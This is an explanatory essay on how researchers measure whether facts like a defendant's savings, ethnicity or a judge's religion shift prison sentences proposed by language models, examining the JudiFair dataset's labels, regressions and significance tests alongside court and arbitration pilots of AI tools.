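# Demographic and non-demographic attributes as sources of bias in automated legal decisions

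## Legal and extra-legal attributes in automated judgments

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce criminal sentences. A researcher can give a model the facts of a theft, instruct it to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law, and ask for a prison term in months. The researcher then submits the same facts again, changing only the statement "Defendant has no savings" to "Defendant has the saving of a million yuan." If the first answer is twelve months and the second is ten, the change in the defendant's savings has reduced the prison term by two months.

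Both sentences come from JudiFair, a collection of test cases that Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built from real Chinese judgments for *LLMs on Trial*, to find out which facts of this kind change the sentence a model imposes. The two cases differ only in the defendant's savings. The prompt also tells the model to treat sentencing factors the case does not mention, such as remorse or surrender to the police, as absent, so the model should not assume that the richer defendant repaid the victim or that the poorer one will steal again.

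### Where language models take part in legal decisions

Automated judgment broadly covers any legal or quasi-legal decision for which a computer supplies or proposes the outcome, such as a prison sentence, release on bail, a simulated juror's verdict, an agency's ruling on a claim, or an award in a dispute between two companies. Software was used in this field before language models were. Many US jurisdictions use COMPAS, before trial, at sentencing and during supervision. This proprietary tool estimates the risk of reoffending from questionnaires and criminal history. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* recounts that in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult the score on condition that it does not determine the sentence and that the judge gives independent reasons. COMPAS has a fixed list of inputs that does not include race, whereas a language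 model takes in the text of the case, so any fact in that text can affect the output, whether or not anybody chose it as an input.

Courts use language models mostly for tasks that support decisions. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a test, announced in June 2026, of assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, states that such tools are to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". India's government is piloting a research assistant for judges, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* by the news agency IANS (2026). Spain permits the use of AI for summaries and drafting support but forbids an AI system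 to issue a final decision.

*AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reported in October that a South African judge used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments while the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft. California judges are testing an AI judicial assistant, and *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) points out that the parties will not know whether it is reviewing their case. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work.

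Private arbitration has gone furthest. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of dispute resolution, opened an "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone, provided both sides opt in. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, the system proposes a reasoned outcome, and a human arbitrator revises it if necessary and issues the award. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea is "to let the AI lead".

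The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not yet produced an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). That month the association also launched a simulator that gives one party an AI-generated decision for information only (American Arbitration Association, 2026), though the decision could still influence whether that party settles. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* adds that the association expects to extend the arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes. Those case files will presumably contain personal facts about the parties far more often than files in construction disputes do. Courts in Quebec annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. Following a Canadian ruling against overreliance on AI, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the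 question of how anyone would notice overreliance without a glaring error such as an invented citation.

None of these court pilots leaves a defendant's sentence to a model. Most of the evidence on bias comes from laboratory tests, in which the model makes the whole decision but no real case is affected. Sun, Zappala and colleagues had three models act as jurors in *LLMs AS SIMULATED JURORS*. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues added social media sentiment to labour disputes to test whether it changed the outcomes. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 50,000 model decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments using short fictional cases.

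Two extra months in a laboratory experiment are evidence only about a draft that a judge might one day receive. The judge may correct the draft, or may accept it because the case list is long and the text reads well. Accepting it for those reasons is an example of automation bias, which is the main reason laboratory results are still relevant to "assistive" tools.

### Why the law keeps some facts out

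When a criminal court punishes a person for an act, the value of the stolen goods, earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender help it judge how serious the act was, how far the person is to blame, or what the punishment needs to achieve. The season of the year is irrelevant to all three. If it affects the sentence anyway, two people who did the same thing get different punishments for no defensible reason.

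Discrimination law adds a further objection for characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or religion. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* distinguishes between different outcomes on similar facts and a higher burden or error rate for one group, neither of which has to be intended. A judge also fails the usual test of apparent bias if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the judge is not impartial. A court that seemed to sentence by religion would fail that test even if nobody could prove what the judge was thinking.

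An **extra-legal attribute** is a fact that the governing law does not allow to affect the decision in the case at hand. The same fact can be irrelevant in one case and decisive in another. A thief's occupation should make no difference to a prison term for theft, but in a bribery case, the defendant's position as an official may be part of what makes the conduct a crime. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded "duty crimes", offences that state officials commit in the course of their work, from their tests of occupation and education.

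Similarly, age is legally relevant only in some ranges. Chinese criminal law makes special provision for defendants under 18 and for the elderly, so the researchers varied defendants' ages only between 18 and 74. Within that range, they treated age differences, such as between 30 and 50, as extra-legal. They capped victims' ages at 59 because Chinese law and sentencing guidance also take into account whether a victim is young or elderly.

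Wealth can also be legally relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. Many legal systems scale a fine to what the offender can pay, so wealth that should not affect a prison term may properly raise a fine. Courts sometimes fault a public body for ignoring a personal characteristic. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada found that the prison service had breached its duties by applying risk-assessment tools to an Indigenous prisoner without taking reasonable steps to validate them for Indigenous offenders. Because the tools might be less accurate for that group, treating all prisoners the same was not enough.

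An audit can't apply one list of forbidden facts to every case. Someone with legal training has to decide which facts are forbidden for each crime, and a mistake at this stage makes a lawful difference look like bias.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which is a legal attribute, and how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant, which is extra-legal on the orthodox view. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as a strict reading of the law requires. Whether a good judge should be that strict is open to dispute. Katz and Zamir designed their experiments around this tension between applying a rule and doing justice to the circumstances, and someone who favours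 the second may want sympathy to have a little influence.

Extra-legal attributes are either demographic or non-demographic. A **demographic attribute** is a characteristic of a person in the case, such as gender, age, ethnicity, religion, wealth or sexual orientation. That person may be a defendant, victim, lawyer or judge. A **non-demographic attribute** is an extra-legal fact about the case, the court or the presentation, such as the level of the court, the season of the crime or the order in which the evidence appears. Research on bias in language models has concentrated on demographic attributes. JudiFair covers both kinds, with 65 attributes in all.

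### Erratic models and biased models

The pair of theft prompts is the basic tool of this research. A **counterfactual prompt** is a copy of a case with only one attribute changed, and the **trigger sentence** is the sentence that states the attribute ("Defendant has no savings"). Hu and colleagues submit each version as a separate query, so the model can't compare the rich and poor defendants and even out its answers.

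One pair of prompts proves very little, because a model may give different answers to identical prompts, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. The two-month gap might have appeared if the researcher had submitted the no-savings version twice. A researcher needs many cases to learn anything, and can then learn two separate things.

**Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which the output changes when the attribute changes, in any direction. **Bias** is a systematic shift of outcomes in one direction for one version of the attribute. For example, suppose two models each sentence a hundred theft cases twice, once with a poor defendant and once with a rich one, and both change their sentence in forty cases. The first model gives the poor defendant the longer term in twenty of those cases and the rich defendant the longer term in the other twenty,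 by similar amounts. The second gives the poor defendant the longer term in all forty. Both models have an inconsistency of 40%, but only the second is biased against the poor. The first is erratic, which is a serious defect in a judge, but its errors don't disadvantage either group overall.

Models seem to be more consistent on some legal tasks than on others. Suttle describes a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions although the facts and the law stayed the same. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study of sentencing prediction, found significant agreement between repeated runs of one model and between different models. The two findings are probably compatible, because a model's answer to a question that divides lawyers is close to random, whereas ordinary sentencing has a customary range that a model can return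 to every time.

### Steady sentences from a biased model

Human judges disagree with one another considerably, and consistency is one of the stronger arguments for letting a model help them. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with the bare question, with the question and worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences showed significantly less disparity than the judges'. Because nobody knows the correct sentence for a fictional case, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark, and every model deviated less from it than the judges did.

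The finding on disparity matters because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. The finding on accuracy is weaker than it seems. Individual judges fall on both sides of the group's average, so a method that always returned the same middling number would beat most of them. That average also includes any leanings the judges share.

Low disparity is compatible with bias. For example, a model might give twelve months to every thief without savings and ten months to every thief with a million yuan, for thefts that are otherwise alike. A group of human judges might give sentences ranging from six to eighteen months, with the same average for rich and poor. Given equal numbers of rich and poor defendants, the model's sentences are all within one month of their mean, while the judges' differ from theirs by as much as six. The model has much less disparity, but only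 the model adds prison time for being poor. To detect this bias, a researcher has to compare sentences between two versions of the same case, one with a rich defendant and one with a poor defendant, because the spread of sentences within a single version doesn't reveal it.

*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (Sun et al., 2025) used language models to rerun a mock-jury experiment, first done with people, that varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting. Across 2,304 responses, the models were more consistent than human jurors, but the defendant's race still affected their judgments. Scale makes a consistent bias worse. Several hundred judges have different leanings that may partly offset one another, and an appeal brings in different people, whereas one model used in every courtroom would repeat the same leaning in every case. A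 consistent bias is easier to find, however, because there is less noise to hide it.

Hu and colleagues tested 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, for bias using 177,100 versions of cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese judicial documents. They concluded that demographic attributes "consistently trigger more pronounced biases" than non-demographic ones. In other words, they claim that facts about who people are cause larger and more consistent disparities than facts about the court or the setting of the crime. "Larger" could mean more months in prison, or only that more of the comparisons pass a statistical test. "More consistent" could mean that the effect appears in most models, or that it has the same direction wherever it appears. Which attribute counts as more biasing can depend on the meaning used. For example, one attribute might add a week to the sentence in all 16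 models, while another might add two years in three of them and nothing in the rest.

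## Which attributes count as demographic

The comparison also depends on which attributes a researcher counts as demographic. Hu and colleagues call each attribute they test a **label** and the options they try for it **values**. For example, defendant gender is a label with the values male, female and non-binary. JudiFair's 65 labels have 161 values in all.

The researchers classify labels as demographic or non-demographic, and also as substance or procedure. Substance labels describe the crime and the people involved in it, while procedure labels describe how the court handles the case. Lawyers, prosecutors and judges belong to procedure, so the defendant's gender is a substance label and the judge's gender is a procedure label.

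| | Demographic | Non-demographic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 22: defendant (11), victim (11) | 3: place, season and time of day of the crime | 25 |
| Procedure | 27: defence lawyer (11), prosecutor (8), judge (8) | 13: restrictions on liberty before trial, court level, court location, panel or single judge, lay assessors, pretrial conference, online broadcast, open or closed trial, appointed or private lawyer, request to replace a judge, referral to the court's judicial committee, length of proceedings, immediate or later judgment | 40 |
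| Total | 49 | 16 | 65 |

The eleven characteristics are gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, occupation, household registration, nationality, political background, religion and wealth. Prosecutors and judges have no labels for education, occupation or nationality. The researchers left out education and occupation because Chinese law sets minimum requirements for these posts. But a defendant's relative, or someone a work unit recommends, may act as defender, so a defender can be a farmer who left school early.

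One of the paper's label lists appears to put victim wealth under the non-demographic heading, next to the location of the crime. This is almost certainly a layout error, because the same lists put the wealth of the other four people under the demographic heading. Taking the list literally would make the split 48 to 17.

### Labels about people other than the defendant

Of the 49 demographic labels, only 11 describe the defendant, while 27 describe the professionals in the courtroom. A finding that demographic labels cause more bias is therefore mostly about people who are not facing prison, and the harm depends on whom the label describes.

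If a model gives longer prison terms to defendants without savings, poor people as a group spend more time in prison. If it gives shorter terms when the victim has no savings, it treats crimes against poor people as less serious. A model that is harsher when the judge is a Buddhist doesn't obviously disadvantage any group of defendants, since all sorts of defendants come before Buddhist judges. Its sentences are arbitrary in much the same way as sentences that depend on the season. One could reasonably group the judge's religion with the court's location rather than the defendant's religion.

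The number of labels on each side also depends partly on how the researchers built the list. They started from LEEC, an earlier dataset of 15,919 Chinese judicial documents in which legal experts had marked 155 kinds of fact. They then added facts that court records rarely contain, such as sexual orientation and almost everything about judges. The demographic labels repeat one template of characteristics for five people, whereas each of the 16 non-demographic labels is a separate idea.

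Nobody has a complete list of legally irrelevant facts from which to draw a fair sample. If the researchers had added the colour of the courtroom walls and the day of the week, the non-demographic labels would probably look less biasing on average, even though the models would be the same.

A **contrast** compares one value of a label with that label's reference value, such as female with male. The 65 labels yield 96 contrasts, 77 demographic and 19 non-demographic. Even if every contrast had the same chance of producing a significant result, there would be about four times as many significant results for demographic contrasts, so the two groups can be compared only by rates or effect sizes.

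The list is also slightly inconsistent. The detailed wording includes some attributes missing from the summary of 65 labels, such as the victim's race (Black, White or Asian), whether the defence lawyer is transgender, and the number of defence lawyers.

### Personal characteristics and circumstances

Wealth, occupation, education, household registration and political background account for 21 of the 49 demographic labels. All five are circumstances that can change during a person's life. Social scientists routinely count education, occupation and income as demographic, so the classification is defensible, but it is broader than the phrase "who people are" suggests.

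Household registration, or *hukou*, is the Chinese system that records where a person officially lives. Chinese researchers often study the difference between rural and urban registration, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that courts punish rural defendants more severely. But they label defendants by whether they are registered locally or in another province. A defendant registered in another province may come from a village or a city, so an effect of this label is weak evidence of bias against rural people.

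The values for political background are Communist Party member, member of one of China's minor "democratic" parties, and common citizen. Party membership is partly a matter of conviction, like religion, and partly a sign of status. If a model gives party members longer terms, this may reflect a judgement that they should have known better, which is about responsibility more than identity.

Some non-demographic labels can indicate a defendant's wealth or occupation. A defendant with an appointed lawyer may have been unable to afford a private one. Pre-trial detention can indicate poverty where release depends on money, though it can also indicate a serious charge. A defendant is more likely to be a farmer if the crime took place in a rural area. If a model responded to an appointed lawyer because it associated one with poverty, JudiFair would record the effect as non-demographic, even though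 the wealth label's effect would have a similar cause.

Discrimination law uses different categories. The Equality Act 2010, the main discrimination statute in Great Britain, protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race in this Act includes nationality and ethnic origin. The Act does not list wealth, occupation or education, but it does cover disability and pregnancy, for which JudiFair has no label. Other legal instruments are broader. For example, the prohibited grounds in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights include property, social origin and political opinion.

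If the demographic category contained only gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, nationality and religion, it would have 28 labels instead of 49. A strong effect of wealth would no longer be evidence of demographic bias, though a poor defendant would have just as much reason to complain about it.

Earlier work didn't settle which attributes count as demographic. *Fairlex* (2022), a benchmark for legal language models covering four jurisdictions, measures fairness across gender, age, nationality or region, language, and legal area. It lists legal area alongside gender, although legal area is a property of the case. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *JustEva*, turned JudiFair's 65 labels into a toolkit that also accepts users' own labels, so another team could test a narrower category without building a new dataset.

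### When the law makes an attribute relevant

Hu and colleagues began with 1,100 randomly chosen documents for each label and removed those involving crimes to which that label was legally relevant. They excluded duty crimes for the education and occupation labels of defendants, victims and defence lawyers. These crimes are mainly in Chapters VIII to X of China's Criminal Law, which cover graft and bribery, dereliction of duty, and violations of duty by military personnel. The exclusion seems overcautious for lawyers, because a lawyer's education has no legal bearing on a bribery charge against the client.

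The exclusion may be too narrow in another respect. Chinese law places embezzlement by a private company's staff among property crimes, in Chapter V. The defendant's job is part of that offence too, but an exclusion based on the three chapters would not cover it. Changing such a defendant from a worker to an unemployed person would produce a case that makes little legal sense.

Age has clearer boundaries, because two sentencing rules set the range of 18 to 74 for defendants. Chinese courts must reduce the punishment of an offender who was under 18 at the time of the crime. For an offender aged 75 or over, they may reduce it if the crime was intentional and must do so if it was negligent. When Hu and colleagues changed an age, they changed it by more than ten years, so a defendant of 30 could become 19 or 45 but not 35. This avoids trivial changes, but the test cannot detect a model that treats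 30 and 35 differently.

The researchers list no exclusions for wealth. JudiFair's prompt has fields for the type of sentence and the number of months but not for a fine, so wealth can remain an extra-legal attribute throughout the dataset. Nationality is less straightforward, because a Chinese court may order the deportation of a foreign offender. A model might shorten the prison term to account for deportation, and a lawyer would have to decide whether that was bias or a defensible judgement about the whole punishment.

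Federal sentencing in the United States follows a different rule, which changed recently. Under the old three-step process, judges calculated a range from the Sentencing Guidelines, considered policy statements on departures from that range and on specific personal characteristics, and then considered the broader statutory factors in 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a). According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), courts had increasingly relied on the last step, which lets judges consider more information about the defendant.

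Since November 1, 2025, judges have calculated the sentencing range and then gone straight to the statutory factors. The National Law Review explains that the 2025 amendments removed the policy statements on specific personal characteristics from the Guidelines. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of the 2026 amendments, which include drug offences and multiple counts but not personal characteristics.

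Even with those statements removed, section 3553(a) still requires a judge to consider "the history and characteristics of the defendant", which can include education and work record. A separate statute requires the Commission to keep its guidelines neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. A judge may therefore consider a defendant's childhood in poverty, although the guidelines themselves must not favour the rich or the poor.

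JudiFair treats a thief's education as extra-legal, but a US federal judge could lawfully give some weight to a defendant's having finished school after an earlier conviction. Anyone adapting the dataset for American cases would need new exclusions, and for some labels, a change in the sentence the model gives would not be enough to establish bias. The researcher would have to determine whether the model had given the fact more weight than the law permits, which is much harder to measure.

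### One attribute, many linked facts

Even a label that the law clearly excludes may not correspond to a single fact. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states a common definition of discrimination: a person is discriminated against if they would have been treated better had their "race and only their race" been different. It is hard to say what that change would involve, because a person of another race might also have grown up in a different neighbourhood, with a different name and accent. Keeping those fixed may remove much of what made race matter.

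The same problem arises for statisticians who study cause and effect through experiments. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) quotes the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "No causation without manipulation", which is hard to apply to race because experimenters cannot assign people a race at random.

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) proposes treating race as a bundle of separable elements instead of one unchangeable trait. Examples include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socio-economic status, according to a summary reproduced in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015). A researcher can't change somebody's race, but can change some of these elements or what another person learns about them.

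Sen and Wasow recommend two research designs. One exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, such as a name on a job application, and measures the response. The other compares people within the same racial group who differ in one element that can change. For example, a researcher might compare the sentences given to two defendants from the same minority, only one of whom speaks the majority language fluently.

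JudiFair is close to the cue design. The researchers can ensure that two versions of a case differ only in the trigger sentence, but they have much less control over what a model associates with that sentence. "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" doesn't specify which of China's 55 recognised minorities the defendant belongs to, and a model may link the phrase to a region, a religion or a lower income. An effect of the ethnicity label could therefore be partly an effect of presumed poverty.

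Evidence from American police reports suggests that such links are strong. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing explicit mentions of race, people's names or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used 1,445 reports that recorded the arrested person's race to test how accurately it could still be predicted after redaction. Their software also removes locations, which can reveal a lot about a person, and a wider range of physical descriptions, such as hairstyles. These extra redactions eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal that remained after the legally required ones.

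Some scholars doubt that a method that changes one attribute can capture racial discrimination at all. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment on grounds of race as an outcome that race caused. Under that definition, a dispute about what changes when race changes is also a dispute about what counts as unlawful discrimination.

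The objection is less damaging to an audit of language models. If a model gives longer sentences to defendants described as "from an ethnic minority", those defendants are worse off, whichever association is responsible. The objection is more serious when a researcher ranks labels by the size of their effects. The farmer label may have a large effect because it changes what the model assumes about income, schooling and home region, whereas "The crime occurred in summer" changes very little else. A demographic label might then rank higher because it carries more information.

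Other details in the case file partly limit how much a model infers about a person from one attribute. Chinese judgments often record a defendant's education and occupation, so a model has less need to guess them from ethnicity. They contain almost nothing personal about the judge, so a sentence about the judge's savings leaves a model more room to guess the judge's other attributes. To separate the effect of occupation from that of wealth, a researcher could state the same savings in both versions of a case and change only whether the defendant was a farmer or a factory worker.

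## How the effect of one attribute is measured

The cases in JudiFair come from LEEC, an earlier dataset of Chinese judgments, which also supplied 13 of the labels. More than 40 legal experts had annotated LEEC by marking the sentence in each document that states a given fact, such as the defendant's ethnicity. Hu and colleagues drew 1,100 documents and searched them for the marked sentences. When they found no exact match, a language model looked for a passage with the same meaning, and legal experts reviewed the results. Some labels needed no search, such as the court's level, which is clear from its name.

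The researchers then wrote a trigger sentence for each value of a label and replaced the original fact with it. This produces three versions of every case for defendant gender and four for religion. Multiplying the 161 values by 1,100 documents gives 177,100, the published size of the dataset. That figure does not subtract the exclusions, such as bribery cases for the occupation label, so some results are probably based on slightly fewer versions.

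The researchers send the prompt separately for each version and instruct the model to ignore its identity as an AI and answer in a fixed format with four entries: the crime, whether the defendant is guilty, the type of sentence, and its length in months. They also state the legal maximum (15 years for one crime, 25 for several) and forbid explanations. Short answers take little compute and are easy to compare, but they contain no reasoning to inspect. A drafting tool in a real court would normally write reasons, and writing them might change the sentence length.

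The prompt illustrates the answer format with an intentional homicide sentence of 180 months, the longest fixed term for a single crime. This example may shift a model's answers towards 180 months. Every version of a case contains the same example, so it can't explain why a model would give rich defendants lighter sentences than poor ones, but it may be one reason why the models sentence much more harshly than the real courts did.

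### How often the sentence changes

The simplest measure is inconsistency, which Hu and colleagues average over all labels:

$$\text{Inconsistency}=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l\,p_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_l}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $p_l$ is the share of documents in which the sentence changes when label $l$ changes, and the weight $w_l$ is the number of usable cases for that label. Suppose that changing the defendant's wealth alters the sentence in 10% of 1,000 cases, and changing the occupation alters it in 40% of the 500 cases left after exclusions. The weighted average is 20%, lower than the unweighted average of 25%, because the wealth label has twice as many cases.

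Labels with many values are likely to score higher, and the weights don't correct for this. If each alternative value had a 10% chance of changing the sentence, wealth, with one alternative, would score 10%. Religion has three alternatives, so it would score about 27%, the chance that at least one of them changes the sentence.

Inconsistency also includes the model's randomness. Amazon's Nova Lite has an inconsistency of 18.6% at a temperature of 0 and 83.7% at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of words more random. The cases and attributes were the same both times, so nearly all of the increase must come from randomness.

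Hu and colleagues don't compare Nova Lite's inconsistency of 18.6% with how often it changes its sentence when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. If that rate were 2%, most of the inconsistency would come from the edits to attributes, but if it were 17%, almost none of it could be attributed to them. In a pretest, they ran each query three times, for a total of 420, and judged the prompt fit for use, but they don't report how often the answers differed.

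### How far the sentence moves in one direction

To measure bias, the researchers estimate a regression for each label and each model:

$$\ln(\text{months}+1)=\gamma+\sum_j \alpha_j\,\text{Treated}_j+\sum_i \beta_i\,\text{ID}_i+\varepsilon$$

$\text{Treated}_j$ equals 1 if a version of the case states value $j$ and 0 otherwise. The reference value has no variable, so the coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the difference between value $j$ and the reference. $\text{ID}_i$ equals 1 for all versions of document $i$, and its coefficient $\beta_i$, called a fixed effect, captures everything that makes the case more or less serious than others. The regression therefore compares each case only with other versions of the same case. $\gamma$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation.

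The logarithm stops a few very long sentences from dominating the result, and it turns differences in months into approximate percentages. Adding 1 allows for sentences of zero months. The researchers also cluster the standard errors by document, so they don't treat several versions of one case as separate cases.

For example, Glm 4, a Chinese model, has a coefficient of −0.055 for defendants with no savings compared with defendants who have a million yuan. Since $e^{-0.055}$ is about 0.946, the poor defendant's sentence is about 5.4% shorter. A sentence of 36 months would become 37 × 0.946 − 1, or about 34 months.

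The 5.4% reduction for savings is an average, and few defendants may receive it. Glm 4 changes its sentence in about 14% of cases when a label changes. If savings mattered in only one case in seven, the same average would require the affected sentences to fall by about a third, from 36 months to 24, while the rest stayed the same. Such arbitrary variation seems worse than a uniform reduction of two months, but both would produce the same coefficient.

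Hu and colleagues count a contrast as significant if its p-value is below 0.1. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if the attribute had no effect. With about a thousand matched cases, very small effects can be significant. For example, Glm 4's coefficient for a defendant registered in another province is 0.010, with a p-value of 0.028. This effect adds about eleven days to a three-year sentence.

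An inconsistent model has larger standard errors, so an effect of the same size may not be significant. The number of significant labels therefore depends partly on how consistent the model is, and a model with few of them may be either fair or just inconsistent. Hu and colleagues found fewer biased labels in the more inconsistent models, and they too suggest that randomness may hide bias.

The main regression covers only prison terms of fixed length. The researchers instructed the model to leave the number of months empty for life imprisonment or death, so a change from fifteen years to life is left out of the analysis. As a check, they counted life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. This reduced the number of significant labels from 27 to 24 for Glm 4 and left it at 39 for Microsoft's Phi 4. They also calculated the standard errors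 in two other ways and removed cases filed before 2014, with similar results. All of these checks reanalyse the same answers, so they don't show whether a differently worded trigger sentence would have produced the same bias.

### Distance from the real sentence

The third measure, **imbalanced inaccuracy**, is a difference between groups in how far the model's sentences lie from those of human judges. Hu and colleagues use the same regression but replace the logged sentence with the absolute error in months:

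$$|\text{predicted}-\text{actual}|=\gamma+\sum_j \alpha_j\,\text{Treated}_j+\sum_i \beta_i\,\text{ID}_i+\varepsilon$$

A model can be biased without any imbalance. For example, a court might sentence a thief to 24 months, while a model gives him 28 months if he has no savings and 20 if he has a million yuan. Both of the model's sentences are off by four months, so the errors are balanced, but the thief would serve eight months longer if he were poor. If the model gave 32 and 28 months instead, the errors would be eight and four months, and both measures would show a difference of four months.

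The second situation is probably much more common. The models' average error is about 65 months, and their average percentage error is 219%. A predicted sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so the models must often predict sentences that are much too long. When both versions get more than the real sentence, the gap between the errors equals the gap between the sentences, and the third measure repeats the second in months. Hu and colleagues found that models with more biased labels also have more labels with imbalanced inaccuracy, but some of that correlation follows from this overlap between the measures.

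The real sentence is also an awkward standard for predictions about an invented defendant. If the court sentenced a man, nobody knows what it would have given a woman in the same case, yet the regression measures the error for the female version against the man's sentence. By contrast, studies of accuracy in tools such as COMPAS usually compare predictions for different real people, each with their own outcome.

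In one published list of these results, the entries for Mistral Small 3 should be in months but repeat the logarithmic coefficients from the bias analysis. This looks like a copying error, because the model's total for imbalanced inaccuracy (18 labels) differs from its total for bias (19).

### How many findings chance would produce

Each model faces 96 contrasts. At a threshold of 10%, a perfectly fair model would still produce 9.6 significant results on average. To decide whether a model has more than that, Hu and colleagues use a binomial test, which they call a Bernoulli test:

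$$p=\sum_{l=k}^{N}\binom{N}{l}\,\tau^{l}(1-\tau)^{N-l}$$

$N$ is the number of contrasts, $\tau$ is the threshold and $k$ is the number of significant results. The term $\binom{N}{l}$ is the number of ways to choose $l$ contrasts out of $N$, and the sum gives the probability that a fair model would have $k$ or more significant results by chance. LFM 40B MoE has 12 significant results. A fair model would have at least that many about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.25), so chance could easily explain them. Phi 4 has 39, and the probability of a fair model having at least that many is practically zero. At a temperature of 0, 14 of the 15 models have more significant results than chance can easily explain.

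The summary table counts biased labels, although it describes them as "label values". Phi 4's count of 39, for example, is the sum of 17 substance labels and 22 procedure labels, out of 65. A label with three significant contrasts counts only once, so these totals shouldn't be used in a test where $N$ is 96, the number of contrasts. Doing so would make the test slightly too cautious, because about 9.2 labels would be flagged by chance alone, compared with 9.6 contrasts.

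The results at a temperature of 1 suggest that the calculation is right and only the column is misleading. Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3 both have a count of 12 in that column, but their p-values of 0.029 and 0.014 are the probabilities of at least 16 and at least 17 findings among 96 contrasts. The researchers therefore seem to have correctly tested contrasts but printed the number of labels. In Phi 4's detailed results, 48 of the 96 contrasts are significant. Repeating the test with the printed counts and 65 labels would give a p-value of about 0.03 for LFM 40B MoE and lead to the wrong conclusion that it was biased.

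The distinction also affects comparisons between demographic and non-demographic attributes. A label with three contrasts has about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 10% for a label with one contrast. Most labels with several contrasts are demographic. If the contrasts were independent, chance alone would flag about 15% of demographic labels and 12% of non-demographic ones, so the share of significant labels would be slightly higher for demographic attributes even if no attribute had an effect.

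The contrasts aren't independent, though the binomial formula assumes they are. Mistral Small 3 gives longer sentences when the judge is a Muslim, a Buddhist or a Christian than when the judge is an atheist. These differences count as three findings, but something odd about the atheist version alone could produce all of them. All 96 contrasts also use the same pool of documents.

Such links don't change the average of 9.6 false alarms, but they make very high and very low totals more common. If the correlation between any two false alarms were 0.05, the standard deviation of the total would rise from about 3 to about 7. Phi 4's 48 significant contrasts would still be far outside the range of chance, but Mistral Small 3's 23 would be slightly less than two standard deviations above the average and no longer clear evidence of bias. A better test would shuffle the values within each document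 many times and count the significant contrasts after each shuffle, since this keeps the shared documents and reference values in the calculation.

Even a valid binomial test shows only that a model has more significant findings than chance would explain, not which of them are false positives. Perhaps eight or nine of Mistral Small 3's 23 findings could be due to chance, so a single significant coefficient from one model is weak evidence that the attribute has an effect.

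### What else the trigger sentence changes

A significant coefficient means that the model's sentencing differs systematically between two texts, which differ in their wording as well as in the attribute. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every counterfactual prompt is a "compound treatment", which changes both the attribute and the words that express it.

In one study, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical exam questions that describe a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, so the first figure may mostly reflect sensitivity to wording rather than gender bias. Legal tasks seem to have the same problem, since *LLMs in Court* reports that minor variations in a prompt materially affect models' legal conclusions on CaseHOLD and LexGLUE, two collections of legal test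 questions.

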